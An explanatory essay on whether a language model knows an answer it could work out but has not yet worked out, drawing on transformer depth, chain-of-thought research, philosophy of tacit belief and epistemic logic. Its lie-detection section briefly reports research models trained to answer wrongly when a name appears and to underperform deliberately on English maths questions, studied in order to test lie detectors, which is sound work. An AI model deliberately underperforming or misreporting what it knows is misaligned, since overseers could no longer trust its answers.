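# Does a language model know an answer it could work out but has not yet worked out?

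## How does answering at once differ from answering after written reasoning?

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and a chat assistant answers a question by continuing the conversation that contains it. It can give the answer alone, or it can write out intermediate steps first. On many questions of arithmetic, logic and planning, these two methods lead to different answers, and the answer that follows written steps is right more often.

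Suppose a user asks a model for 4,837 × 6,291 and allows only a number in reply. The model gives a wrong number of about the right size. When the user asks again and leaves room for the working, the same model writes out the multiplication and gets the correct answer, 30,429,567. Did it know the answer the first time? It already had the two factors, the times table and the method, which in one sense was everything it needed. But the product itself may not have been anywhere in the network when the model gave the wrong number.

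The puzzle matters for tests of whether models lie. Such tests need questions with checkable answers, and arithmetic supplies plenty of them. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then searched the models' internals for the correct answers. Five of their twelve datasets were computations: sums, differences, products, squares and modular arithmetic. Anyone building such a test has to decide how to treat a wrong answer to 4,837 × 6,291. If the model had the correct product available internally but gave another number, the reply may be a lie. If the model could not compute the product at that moment, the reply is an arithmetic error, and a lie detector that doesn't flag it is working correctly.

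### What happens before a token comes out

Models handle text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a few digits. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, which a fixed sequence of layers transforms. A layer's output numbers are called its activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer first brings in information from earlier positions in the text, an operation called attention, and then transforms the result at each position separately. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields the next token. The software then appends that token to the text and runs the network again.

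A model's number of layers is fixed before training, so a single pass uses the same number for 2 + 2 as for 4,837 × 6,291. A pass can do many operations in parallel, but far fewer in sequence, where each needs the result of the one before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", which takes only two steps. The model must identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. If the network stores the first fact around layer 20 and the second around layer 10, the pass has already gone through the layer where it could have looked up the spouse by the time it identifies Lennon.

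Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantified the limit by breaking the network's arithmetic into elementary operations and bounding the longest chain of them between one token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,662 operations at the longest input the model accepts, but many of those operations go into adding up long lists of numbers inside a single layer. By their formula, doubling the length of the input adds only 20 operations to the chain. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Ceiling of a Task*, writing that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper.

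The amount of computation before each token is less fixed in some newer designs, which can go through long chains of steps without writing anything down. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, lists looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before each token, and latent-reasoning models such as Meta's COCONUT, which feed the last layer's activations back into the first layer without producing text in between.

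### What writing the steps down changes

Long multiplication shows where the chain lies. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, split the work into columns. The total $t_k$ of column $k$ is the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column before plus every product of two digits whose positions add up to $k$. The last digit of that total is the digit $c_k$ of the answer, and the rest moves on as the next carry:

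$$t_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\,b_{k-i}, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \frac{t_k - c_k}{10}$$

The carry into the rightmost column is zero, and so is any digit beyond a factor's fourth. For 4,837 × 6,291 the columns work out like this:

| k | Products of digits | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×1 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 7×9 + 3×1 | 66 | 0 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
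| 2 | 7×2 + 3×9 + 8×1 | 49 | 6 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7×6 + 3×2 + 8×9 + 4×1 | 124 | 5 | 129 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3×6 + 8×2 + 4×9 | 70 | 12 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 8×6 + 4×2 | 56 | 8 | 64 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 4×6 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The sixteen products of digits do not depend on each other, so a network can compute them in parallel, but the carries pass from column to column. The digits at the ends are still easy, since the final 7 is 7 × 1 and a rough estimate gives the opening 30 million. The middle digits are more error-prone. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, and the models learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last. A wrong direct answer can therefore have the right digits at both ends.

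When the model writes out its reasoning, it starts with 4,837 × 1 = 4,837, then 4,837 × 90 = 435,330, then the running sum 440,167. It adds 4,837 × 200 = 967,400 to get 1,407,567, and then 4,837 × 6,000 = 29,022,000 to get 30,429,567. The passes that produced 440,167 have used all their layers, but the next pass starts again at the first layer, with that sum in its input and as easy to read as the digits of the question. It doesn't have to redo the work behind the sum, so it can use all its layers for the next step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through written text. A thousand tokens of reasoning give a thousand passes in series, each able to use the results of earlier ones. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that this lets transformers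 do a kind of step-by-step computation they otherwise can't.

Even a two-layer transformer can learn to multiply four-digit numbers directly. Bai and colleagues studied one whose training began with the written steps and then removed them bit by bit, after which it multiplied without error. The same architecture made almost no progress when trained in the ordinary way on questions and answers. Whether a given model can answer directly therefore depends on what it learned in training, and the standard example has to change as models do. For a model that can multiply 4,837 × 6,291 at once, a longer product will serve the same purpose. In a June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check, sanand0 (2025) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right, up to nine digits by nine. The write-up doesn't include whether the models reasoned before they replied,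 so it is weak evidence about direct answers.

### Grades of access to an answer

There are several stages between an answer the model has ready and one it cannot reach. A convenient way to sort them is by the minimum the model must be allowed before it answers in order to get the question right.

The model recalls some answers from training. For example, 12 × 12 = 144 appears many times in the training data, so the model can produce it without multiplying. Recall is easy to mistake for calculation when only the answer is visible. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 80 to 90 percent of the problems from some well-known mathematics competitions without written reasoning, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. A model that was calculating would have done worse on the hard ones, so Greenblatt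 attributed these scores to memory and assembled a fresher set of problems.

The model computes other answers within a single forward pass. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that when Llama 3.1 8B has to name the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February. When the researchers altered the internal sum, the month in the answer changed with it, which is good evidence that the model uses the sum. Balesni and colleagues ruled out recall by teaching models an invented fact, that the favourite programming language of someone named Kevin is Python, and then asking who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The models often answered correctly, though no document in their original training data could have contained that answer.

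A stranger grade includes answers that a model reaches only with filler tokens or a repeated question. Filler is text without content, such as a count from 1 to 300, placed between the problem and the answer. It contains no intermediate results and adds no depth, but it gives the network more positions at which to work in parallel, and recent models make some use of them. Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of Greenblatt's fresher problems when answering directly and 51 percent with filler. Repeating the problem helped about as much. He and colleagues prove, however, that on tasks that are serial enough, no filler or restatement can replace the content of the written steps.

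Other answers are reasoning-dependent, meaning that a given model reliably gets them right after written reasoning but not directly. Opus 4.5 solved about 91 percent of the same problems when it could reason first, so a large part of the set has reasoning-dependent answers for this model. The product 4,837 × 6,291 is also a reasoning-dependent answer for the model in the opening case.

The last kind of answer requires a tool. For example, a model can get the outcome of a simulation with billions of steps by writing a program and running it. It is debatable whether the model has access to such an answer or only knows where to get it. When Redwood Research measures depth, it treats the computer that runs a tool call as outside the AI system.

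A grade depends on both the question and the model. The same multiplication problem can be reasoning-dependent for one model, while another computes the answer within a single forward pass.

### What counts as a direct answer

It seems best to define a direct answer as one with no written reasoning before it, however many forward passes its own tokens take. People often describe such an answer as the work of "a single forward pass", which is imprecise for two reasons. First, the network also processes every token of the prompt, and it can do useful work there before the answer begins. In the two-layer multiplier, the first layer computed products of digit pairs and left them at scattered positions in the text, and the second layer collected the ones it needed. Second, an answer usually runs to several tokens, each of which becomes input for the next. A model that handles digits in groups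 of up to three needs at least three passes to write 30,429,567, and one that writes digit by digit needs eight. Some of the products in the two-layer model were stored at the positions of answer digits it had already written.

A model that cannot reason in writing also differs from one that could but does not. Greenblatt told the models to reply with just the number and, where the interface allowed, started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue from there. Balesni and colleagues instructed models to answer directly, with no other text before or after. A model that has thousands of tokens available for reasoning but gives a number immediately may get the same wrong product as a model that was kept from reasoning. But it had an easy way to find the right one and didn't use it, which is closer to carelessness than to inability.

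Many current models reason in text that the user never sees, so even a reply that is only a number may not be a direct answer. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained one such model to underperform on mathematics questions in English but answer normally in other languages. If a model like that works out 30,429,567 in its reasoning and then reports something else, it clearly had the product before it replied.

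### Truth, knowledge and lies as separate labels

A test item can have three labels, which are easy to confuse in arithmetic. The truth label is the correct answer, here 30,429,567. The knowledge label records whether the model knows that answer. The lie label records whether the model's statement is a lie, which under the usual definitions depends on what the model believes.

We can find the truth label for a computable question by working out the answer, but this doesn't give us the other two labels. On the harder modular arithmetic questions of Mallen and colleagues, even a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) trained on the correct answers scored only 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The models seem to have held little information about the correct answers, at least in a form so simple a probe could detect. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues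 (2026) build their detectors around "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and note that such a statement may happen to be true. A model would make such a statement if it believed the product was 30,429,557 and answered 30,429,567 in order to mislead.

Recent work on lie detection tries to establish whether a model knows an answer before labelling its reply a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards questions that the model gets wrong when it has no incentive to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and answered incorrectly on a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. This works fairly well for ordinary facts, because a model that can recall a capital city can usually do so with or without written steps. For 4,837 × 6,291, the result depends on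 whether the model can write out its working when it is tested without a reason to lie. If it can, it passes and the product counts as known, but if it has to answer at once, it fails and the question is dropped. Theoretical work can avoid this difficulty by assumption. In a footnote to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) mention that one agent may infer more than another because it has more computing power, but they then assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world, which rules out an agent that gets the product wrong only because it hasn't worked it out.

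## Do we already believe what we could easily work out?

Philosophers asked a version of this question about people long before language models existed. Someone who can do long multiplication and has just read "4,837 × 6,291" is much like the model in the opening case. Most people would hesitate to say she already believes the product is 30,429,567. But she surely believes that the solar system has fewer than a thousand planets, though she has probably never considered that either. Both truths follow from things she already accepts, so why does she seem to believe only one of them?

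The debate is mostly about belief, but it bears on knowledge too, because most philosophers treat knowledge as a kind of belief. On that view, if she doesn't believe that the product is 30,429,567, she doesn't know it.

### Occurrent, standing and tacit belief

A belief is occurrent while the person is thinking it. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute, and she may be thinking this as she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. When her attention moves on, it becomes a standing belief, which she still holds without thinking about it and can recall when the subject comes up again. At any moment, nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing.

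Tacit beliefs are odder because the person has never had the thought. Hardly anyone has considered whether Ronald McDonald was once president of the United States, yet anyone who knows the character would immediately say no. The usual test for a tacit belief is whether the person could easily derive it from what they already believe, in this case that Ronald McDonald is an invented clown and that presidents are real people.

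Philosophers need a category such as tacit belief because people seem to believe so many things. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, describes Cynthia, who has four bottles of Lucky Lager in her fridge door. She presumably believes that the fridge contains fewer than 100 bottles of beer, fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on indefinitely. She would agree to each of these if asked, would be surprised to find one false, and relies on them when she acts. Even without this endless series, varying nine details such as brand, price and location, with ten options for each, gives a billion beliefs about the same bottles. Cynthia's memory can hardly have a separate entry for each. More plausibly, she stores a few facts and the others follow from them.

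The test's weak point is the word "easily". Swiftness comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) observes, so the test can't draw a sharp boundary between what a person tacitly believes and what merely follows from her beliefs. The test also seems to count too much as belief. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can work out in a second or two that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Schwitzgebel thinks that people who don't spend their time on such things don't believe this until they have done the sum, and that seems right.

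### Holding a belief and being ready to form one

*Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*, a 1994 paper by the philosopher Robert Audi, draws a distinction that applies to this example. For Audi, a dispositional belief is one that the person already holds and only needs to retrieve. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that the person doesn't yet have. Someone who knows the rule about digits is disposed to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3, and she forms the belief when she adds the digits. The terms can be confusing, because some philosophers also use "dispositional" for tacit beliefs.

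One reason to distinguish believing something from being ready to believe it is that beliefs affect what people do and expect before any question comes up. Suppose a teacher has 112 stickers to share equally among three pupils. If she already believes that 112 is not divisible by 3, she will expect leftovers before she starts. If she is only ready to form that belief, she may deal out 37 each and be mildly surprised to have one left. The distinction also helps explain why people calculate. They do it to find something out, which would be a strange description of recalling a belief they already had.

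Without the distinction, we would also have to credit people with too many beliefs. Anyone who had learned arithmetic would believe the answer to every sum she could do quickly. Schwitzgebel gives a more extreme example, a person who has some contradictory beliefs, as most people probably do. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction in only a few steps, so if being able to derive a claim quickly were enough for believing it, she would arguably believe everything.

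Trivial truths are hard to classify using Audi's distinction. Cynthia has never formed a belief that her fridge contains fewer than 100 bottles, so she can't retrieve one, and she seems to have only a disposition to believe it. But she already acts on it when she opens the door without bracing for bottles to fall out. People can retrieve their ordinary standing beliefs and also act on them, while Cynthia does neither with 112. Since she acts on trivial truths without having anything to retrieve, a defender of the distinction has to decide whether retrieval or action matters. One could insist on retrieval and say that people don't really have these beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia comes close to this when it says that people presumably do not currently believe the truth about Ronald McDonald, though one may want to say that they believed it tacitly.

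Retrieval is also hard to tell apart from inference by speed, because making a new inference can take less time than recalling an old memory. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, point out that someone may need longer to recall an old password than to judge whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush, a question she has surely never considered. This doesn't show that the distinction isn't real, since many real distinctions have unclear boundaries.

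### What the mind stores and how the person would act

Whether Cynthia believes the trivial truths depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have two main views. Representationalists hold that believing something means having a mental representation with that content, which plays the right role in reasoning and action. In the best-known version, which Jerry Fodor defended, the representation is something like a sentence in an internal language. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act, feel and reason in the ways that go with it, whatever the internal mechanism.

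Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are strict representationalists, who hold that people literally believe only what they have stored. On their view, someone who has stored "there are eight planets" doesn't believe that there are fewer than 127 until she infers it. They expect her, all else being equal, to confirm the stored sentence faster than the inferred one. All else is often not equal, as their own password example shows, and Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate the time it takes to make an inference from the time it takes to understand the words. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also concede that a scientifically respectable theory of this kind "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what, but they regard that as a fault in the intuitions.

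More generous representationalists also count as beliefs whatever a person can quickly derive from the stored items. Others argue that people can store beliefs in formats other than sentences, such as maps. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets also shows that there are fewer than nine and fewer than 127, so someone who stores the map may not need to infer these facts. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) also defends representationalism by pointing to the variety of formats in which people store beliefs. This helps with planets and fridges, but it helps less with multiplication, since it is hard to think of an ordinary mental picture of 4,837 and 6,291 from which a person could read off the product.

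*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2000) gives the dispositional account that philosophers discuss most. On this account, each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so, go to the fridge when she wants one, feel surprise if it is gone, and conclude that there is beer in the house. She has the belief if she fits the stereotype well enough. No single disposition is necessary, and how much fit is enough varies with the context.

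This leaves room for in-between cases. In Schwitzgebel's example, Ellen studied Spanish for four years and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses *anarquista* as a masculine noun when the anarchist is a man. We can say she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to know whether she will make mistakes when speaking. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is nothing more to discover about what she "really" believes.

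Representationalists reply that there is often something further to discover. A person may still have a name stored but be losing access to it, or may no longer have it stored, and a psychologist could try to find out which by testing recall and recognition separately. Representationalists also argue that dispositions need explaining. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an old experiment in which people sorted playing cards. People asked to pick out spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer errors than people asked to pick out cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. The obvious explanation is that the two groups represented the task differently. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a dispositionalist can report that one group was disposed to sort slowly but can't explain why.

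As in the card experiment, "4,837 × 6,291" and "30,429,567" are two ways of picking out one thing. A person who has only the first may be unable, for instance, to say at once whether the number is greater than 30,429,560. In a sense she can already refer to the right number, but not in a form that helps with that task.

Schwitzgebel replies, in the abstract of *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), that representationalists commit themselves to a cartoon sketch of how the mind is built. Nobody has shown that Cynthia stores "there is Lucky Lager in the fridge" and infers "there is beer in the fridge", or the other way round. Representationalists are right that the mechanism matters for explaining why a person can answer one question and not another, but it would be rash to assume that the mechanism stores a tidy list of sentences.

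### From fewer than 127 planets to an unproved theorem

The five truths below, ordered by how hard they are to work out, show where these views disagree. Imagine a numerate adult who has never considered any of them, though she may remember 12 + 9 from school. The last is Fermat's last theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. For that row, suppose she is a mathematician in 1950, decades before the proof, who accepts axioms from which the theorem follows.

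| Truth | If she believes only what she has stored | If she also believes what she can easily derive | If believing is fitting a pattern of dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are fewer than 127 planets | Not believed | Believed | Believed |
| 12 + 9 = 21 | Believed if she remembers it | Believed | Believed, or very nearly |
| 17 × 24 = 408 | Not believed | Unclear | In between, closer to not believed |
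| 4,837 × 6,291 = 30,429,567 | Not believed | Not believed | Not believed |
| Fermat's last theorem | Not believed | Not believed | Not believed |

The strict view has the sharpest line, which separates what a person remembers from what she works out. This is a reasonable place for a line, because remembering and inferring are different processes. But 12 + 9 is an awkward case. Some adults remember the answer, while others add 10 and subtract 1. Both reply in about a second and behave alike at the shops. On the strict view, one has a belief that the other lacks, which seems a lot to conclude from a difference that neither may ever notice.

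If we already believe whatever we could easily work out, the line between what we believe and what we don't falls somewhere around 17 × 24, and the test gives no reason to place it more exactly. A limit of three seconds or four steps would be a stipulation. Logicians and computer scientists have tried to replace "easily" with a measured amount of computing, which at least makes the stipulation explicit. The line also depends on the person. By this test, a calculating prodigy who multiplies four-digit numbers in a moment already believes the answer to 4,837 × 6,291, just as most people already believe the answer to 12 + 9.

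An example from the philosopher David Lewis raises a deeper problem. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs rule out the third, which is easy to see when they are considered together, but Lewis hadn't considered them together. His explanation, which Drayson recounts in *The fragmented mind*, was that different fragments of a person's beliefs come into action in different situations. So a conclusion may be easy to derive from someone's beliefs and still play no part in her thinking, because she never has the premises in mind together. A language model can fail in a similar way when it has both facts about John Lennon but can't combine them within one forward pass. To deal with such cases, "easily derivable" has to mean that the person is disposed to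 derive the conclusion when it matters.

The dispositional view treats belief as a matter of degree, with no sharp cutoff, and it gives the most informative description of the middle rows. If someone tells our numerate adult that 17 × 24 is 418, she probably won't be surprised, but she would object to 4,000. If someone tells her that 4,837 × 6,291 is three million, or a number ending in 4, she can quickly see that it is wrong. She is as ready to say that the product is around 30 million and ends in 7 as to answer 12 + 9, but she isn't disposed to prefer 30,429,567 to 30,429,557. A model's wrong direct answer can show the same pattern.

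For dispositionalists, whether someone believes an answer can depend on which triggering condition they choose. Suppose a woman can't multiply two numbers immediately but can do it with paper and two minutes. With enough time and enough colleagues, perhaps she could also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. If that trigger counted, everyone would believe nearly everything that follows from their beliefs. A dispositionalist therefore needs a reason to deny that the woman already believes the product and only lacks the paper to show it.

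In Schwitzgebel's discussion of excuses, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but keeps quiet because speaking would set off a bomb. His silence doesn't count against the belief because everything else about him fits it. He still says to himself that the beer is there, and he would be surprised to find it gone. Someone who needs paper to work out a long product is different. Before she calculates, she can't say the answer to herself, a wrong middle digit wouldn't surprise her, and she doesn't rely on the right one in anything else she does. The whole pattern appears only after she has calculated, so lack of paper is a poor excuse. Schwitzgebel is more cautious about the general case. He lists failure to reason correctly among the conditions that make it vague what someone believes, and he doubts that any firm rule separates good excuses from bad ones. That caution is reasonable for 17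 × 24, but with the longer product she seems to show too little of the pattern for her belief to be in doubt.

Schwitzgebel says that people who can't recall an old acquaintance's surname can often confirm it when they hear it, and that this puts them part of the way towards believing it. Someone who couldn't produce 30,429,567 but reliably picked it out from close alternatives would be in a similar position. The alternatives would have to be about the same size and end in the same digit, or she could choose correctly from her rough estimate alone.

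One theory of belief implies that anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes Fermat's theorem. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* describes the theory, which says that the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths are true in every possible world, so they all have the same content, and anyone who believes one of them believes them all. The encyclopedia calls a result of this kind absurd. Robert Stalnaker, who defends the theory, tries to avoid it by treating mathematical beliefs as beliefs about sentences, for example that the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth. Few philosophers have followed him. Our mathematician may have believed the theorem because no one had found a counterexample, but its following from her axioms did not make her believe it.

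With that exception, the views differ mainly on the upper rows, where the truths are trivial or nearly so. On these views, a person who hasn't multiplied 4,837 by 6,291 doesn't yet believe the answer. If the same theories apply to language models, a model can reach a reasoning-dependent answer but doesn't yet believe it. This would change if the model turned out to have the answer in some internal form that it fails to use, which is an empirical question.

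Some philosophers prefer not to give a single verdict. Drayson describes a proposal by Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo to specify what information is available to someone relative to different purposes. On their proposal, the product is available to our numerate adult for filling in a tax form at her desk, but not for shouting out an answer in a quiz. This is close to stating the conditions whenever we say that a model can answer a question. The proposal avoids much of the dispute over the word "belief", but anyone who asks what she believed during the quiz still has to say which purpose counts.

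### Otto's notebook and the blank page

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for beliefs only inside the person. Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* that part of a mind can be outside the skull. Their best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to write down useful information he learns. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, reads that it is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and does the same. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. They write that the notebook "plays for Otto the same role that memory plays for Inga" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*).

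The conclusion is controversial, but suppose it is correct. If Otto can hold a belief on paper, could a person with a pencil and an empty page already believe the answer she is about to write there? She can work out the product on the page about as reliably as Otto can look up the address.

The argument doesn't extend to a blank page. Otto's page counts because the address is already on it. If someone changed "53rd" to "63rd", Otto would walk to the wrong street, just as Inga would if her memory changed. A blank page has no mark that anyone could alter to make the woman doing the multiplication believe the product is 30,429,557. If she makes a mistake carrying a digit, she will write and believe the wrong number. If the page has the two factors and instructions for long multiplication on it, then on Clark and Chalmers's view she may believe those things. But whether she also believes the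 product is the same question as before, with the premises on paper instead of in her head.

An answer can be fixed in advance without anyone believing it yet. If the brain of a person doing a multiplication works predictably, her present state determines what she will write, and the same is true of a model whose software always picks the most probable token. But the axioms of arithmetic also determine the product, and nobody concludes that everyone who accepts the axioms believes it. Otto can use the address in his notebook straight away, to give directions or choose a train, whereas the product can't be used like that until someone has done the calculation.

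The philosopher Brie Gertler separates Clark and Chalmers's argument into a part about processing and a part about beliefs, which helps explain why it is tempting to treat a blank page like Otto's notebook. In the part about processing, if someone always carries a calculator and uses it constantly, the calculator may be part of the system with which she thinks. The part about beliefs depends on the example of Otto's notebook. A pencil and blank paper are like the calculator. They may well extend what she can work out, and a language model's room for written reasoning may do the same for the model. But she doesn't believe every product her calculator could display.

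Once a model has written part of its reasoning, it has something closer to Otto's notebook. If someone changed the running sum in the text from 440,167 to 440,157, the error would probably carry through the rest of the calculation. Once the model has written the product, 30,429,567, Clark and Chalmers's argument gives some reason to say that it holds the answer, at least while the text remains in its context and it still relies on it. If the software deletes the reasoning before the user's next question, the model can no longer look up the product, like Otto after he has lost his notebook, though it may be able to work it out again.

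## Can knowledge be defined by how much computing it takes?

Logicians and computer scientists had their own reason to replace the word "easily" in the test for tacit belief with an amount of computing. The standard logic of knowledge doesn't account for computing, so it implies that everyone knows far more than they do.

### Why the standard logic credits everyone with every product

The standard logic goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. On Hintikka's definition, knowing something means having information that rules out every possibility in which it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but can't see it. Her hen always clucks and the dog never barks. When Zoe hears clucking, she can rule out every situation without a hen, but she can't tell a yard with a dog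 from a yard without one. So she knows that there is a hen and doesn't know whether there is a dog. Logicians call these situations possible worlds and write the rule like this:

$$w \vDash K_a\,p \iff w' \vDash p \ \text{ for every world } w' \text{ that } a \text{ cannot tell apart from } w$$

In words, agent $a$ knows $p$ in world $w$ exactly when $p$ is true in every world that $a$ can't tell apart from $w$.

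Suppose Zoe knows $p$ and also knows that $p$ implies $q$. Both are true in every world she can't rule out, and $q$ is true in any possible world where both are true. So $q$ is true in every world she can't rule out, which is all it takes for her to know $q$. The same argument works for each line of a proof, however long. This result, called logical omniscience, means that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every product, including 4,837 × 6,291, without multiplying anything.

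Hintikka recognized from the start that a person may fail to see that $p$ entails $q$, especially when both are complicated. His first remedy was to call a person's denial of a distant consequence of what she knows "indefensible" rather than inconsistent. Critics objected that this finds fault with the statement, when the real problem is the thinker's limited powers. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) opens with a related, earlier passage by Alan Turing, who attributes the view that machines can't surprise us to the fallacy of assuming that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with the fact.

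The omniscient notion has survived because it is useful for describing what information a system contains, whether or not the system can use it. Computer scientists call this implicit knowledge, as opposed to explicit knowledge, which an agent can compute and act on. *Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern, Moses and Vardi, gives the clearest example, in which two agents receive an encrypted message but only one has the secret key. The encrypted text contains all the information about the original, so both agents know the content implicitly. Only the agent with the key knows it explicitly, because the other would need a great deal of computing power to recover it. Security engineers need both notions, sometimes in one sentence, as when Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, describes an agent who knows implicitly that an eavesdropper can't compute a secret.

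On Hintikka's definition, a model that has just read "4,837 × 6,291" knows the product implicitly. This may be what people mean when they say that the model already had everything it needed. But a calculator with a flat battery would also know the product implicitly on this definition, if we were willing to call it an agent, so implicit knowledge can't distinguish a model that was able to give the right answer from one that wasn't.

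### Knowledge as what a procedure returns

Halpern and colleagues (1994) defined explicit knowledge by means of the agent's own procedure. They split the agent's state into local data $\ell$, such as the cards a blackjack player has seen, and a local algorithm $A$, which is the player's method for judging the game. The algorithm takes a statement and the data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of $p$, written $X\,p$, when the answer is "Yes":

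$$X\,p \iff A(p,\ell) = \text{“Yes”}$$

A "No" means the agent doesn't know that $p$ is true, which is different from knowing that $p$ is false. A "?" means the agent can't compute whether it knows $p$. An expert and a novice may look at the same cards but know different things, because the expert has a better algorithm.

This definition avoids omniscience, since an algorithm can return "Yes" for the axioms of arithmetic and "?" for a product that follows from them. But an algorithm could also return "Yes" for something false. Halpern and colleagues therefore call an algorithm sound if it returns "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows $p$, and "No" only when the agent doesn't. They say that without soundness, the definition captures belief. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, because an algorithm that always returns "?" meets it.

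The full condition covers every statement and every state in which the agent uses the algorithm, so presumably no language model meets it. Halpern and colleagues allow a version restricted to chosen statements and data. For instance, we could ask whether a model is sound on products of four-digit numbers when it must answer at once. If it answers "Yes" to the false equation 4,837 × 6,291 = 30,429,557, it is not sound on these products, and on this definition it believes the equation.

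Defining knowledge by computation also requires saying what counts as having an algorithm. For any statement, either a program that always prints "Yes" or one that always prints "No" gives the right verdict on whether the agent knows it, and anyone can run both. Nobody gains knowledge that way, because they would also have to know which program to trust. Halpern and colleagues address this by counting only the algorithm the agent uses in its present state. That restriction matters for language models because they can carry out very different procedures depending on the prompt.

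To apply the definition to a model, we can treat the network and the software that runs it as the algorithm, and the text in front of it as the data. The network also stores facts, so the division isn't clean, but Halpern and colleagues accept that one can often draw it in more than one way. A larger difficulty is deciding how much time the algorithm gets. They assume that it finishes within one round, a basic unit of activity whose length the modeller chooses, and they split longer computations over several successive states. If a round allows only enough time for a direct answer, the model doesn't know the product when it reads the question. It writes down a running sum, which becomes part of its data for the next round, and some rounds later it knows the product. But the model knows the product from the beginning if one round is long enough for the whole reasoned reply. Halpern and colleagues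 treat the length of a round as a matter of convenience, so their definition doesn't determine whether the model knows the product at the start until someone chooses that length.

### Putting a clock on knowledge

H. N. Duc's 2001 doctoral thesis builds a time limit into the definition of knowledge. In Duc's notation, $K^n_i\,p$ means that agent $i$, if asked about $p$, can reliably derive the answer within $n$ units of time. The thesis gives the reason under the heading *Why explicit knowledge is not enough*: what agents do depends on what they can work out before they have to act. A chess player, for example, has until her clock runs out. Someone with an hour to finish a job may still meet the deadline even if she doesn't yet know which steps to take, because she may work out a plan in time. An opponent who knows her deadline can also predict what she will and won't have worked out by then.

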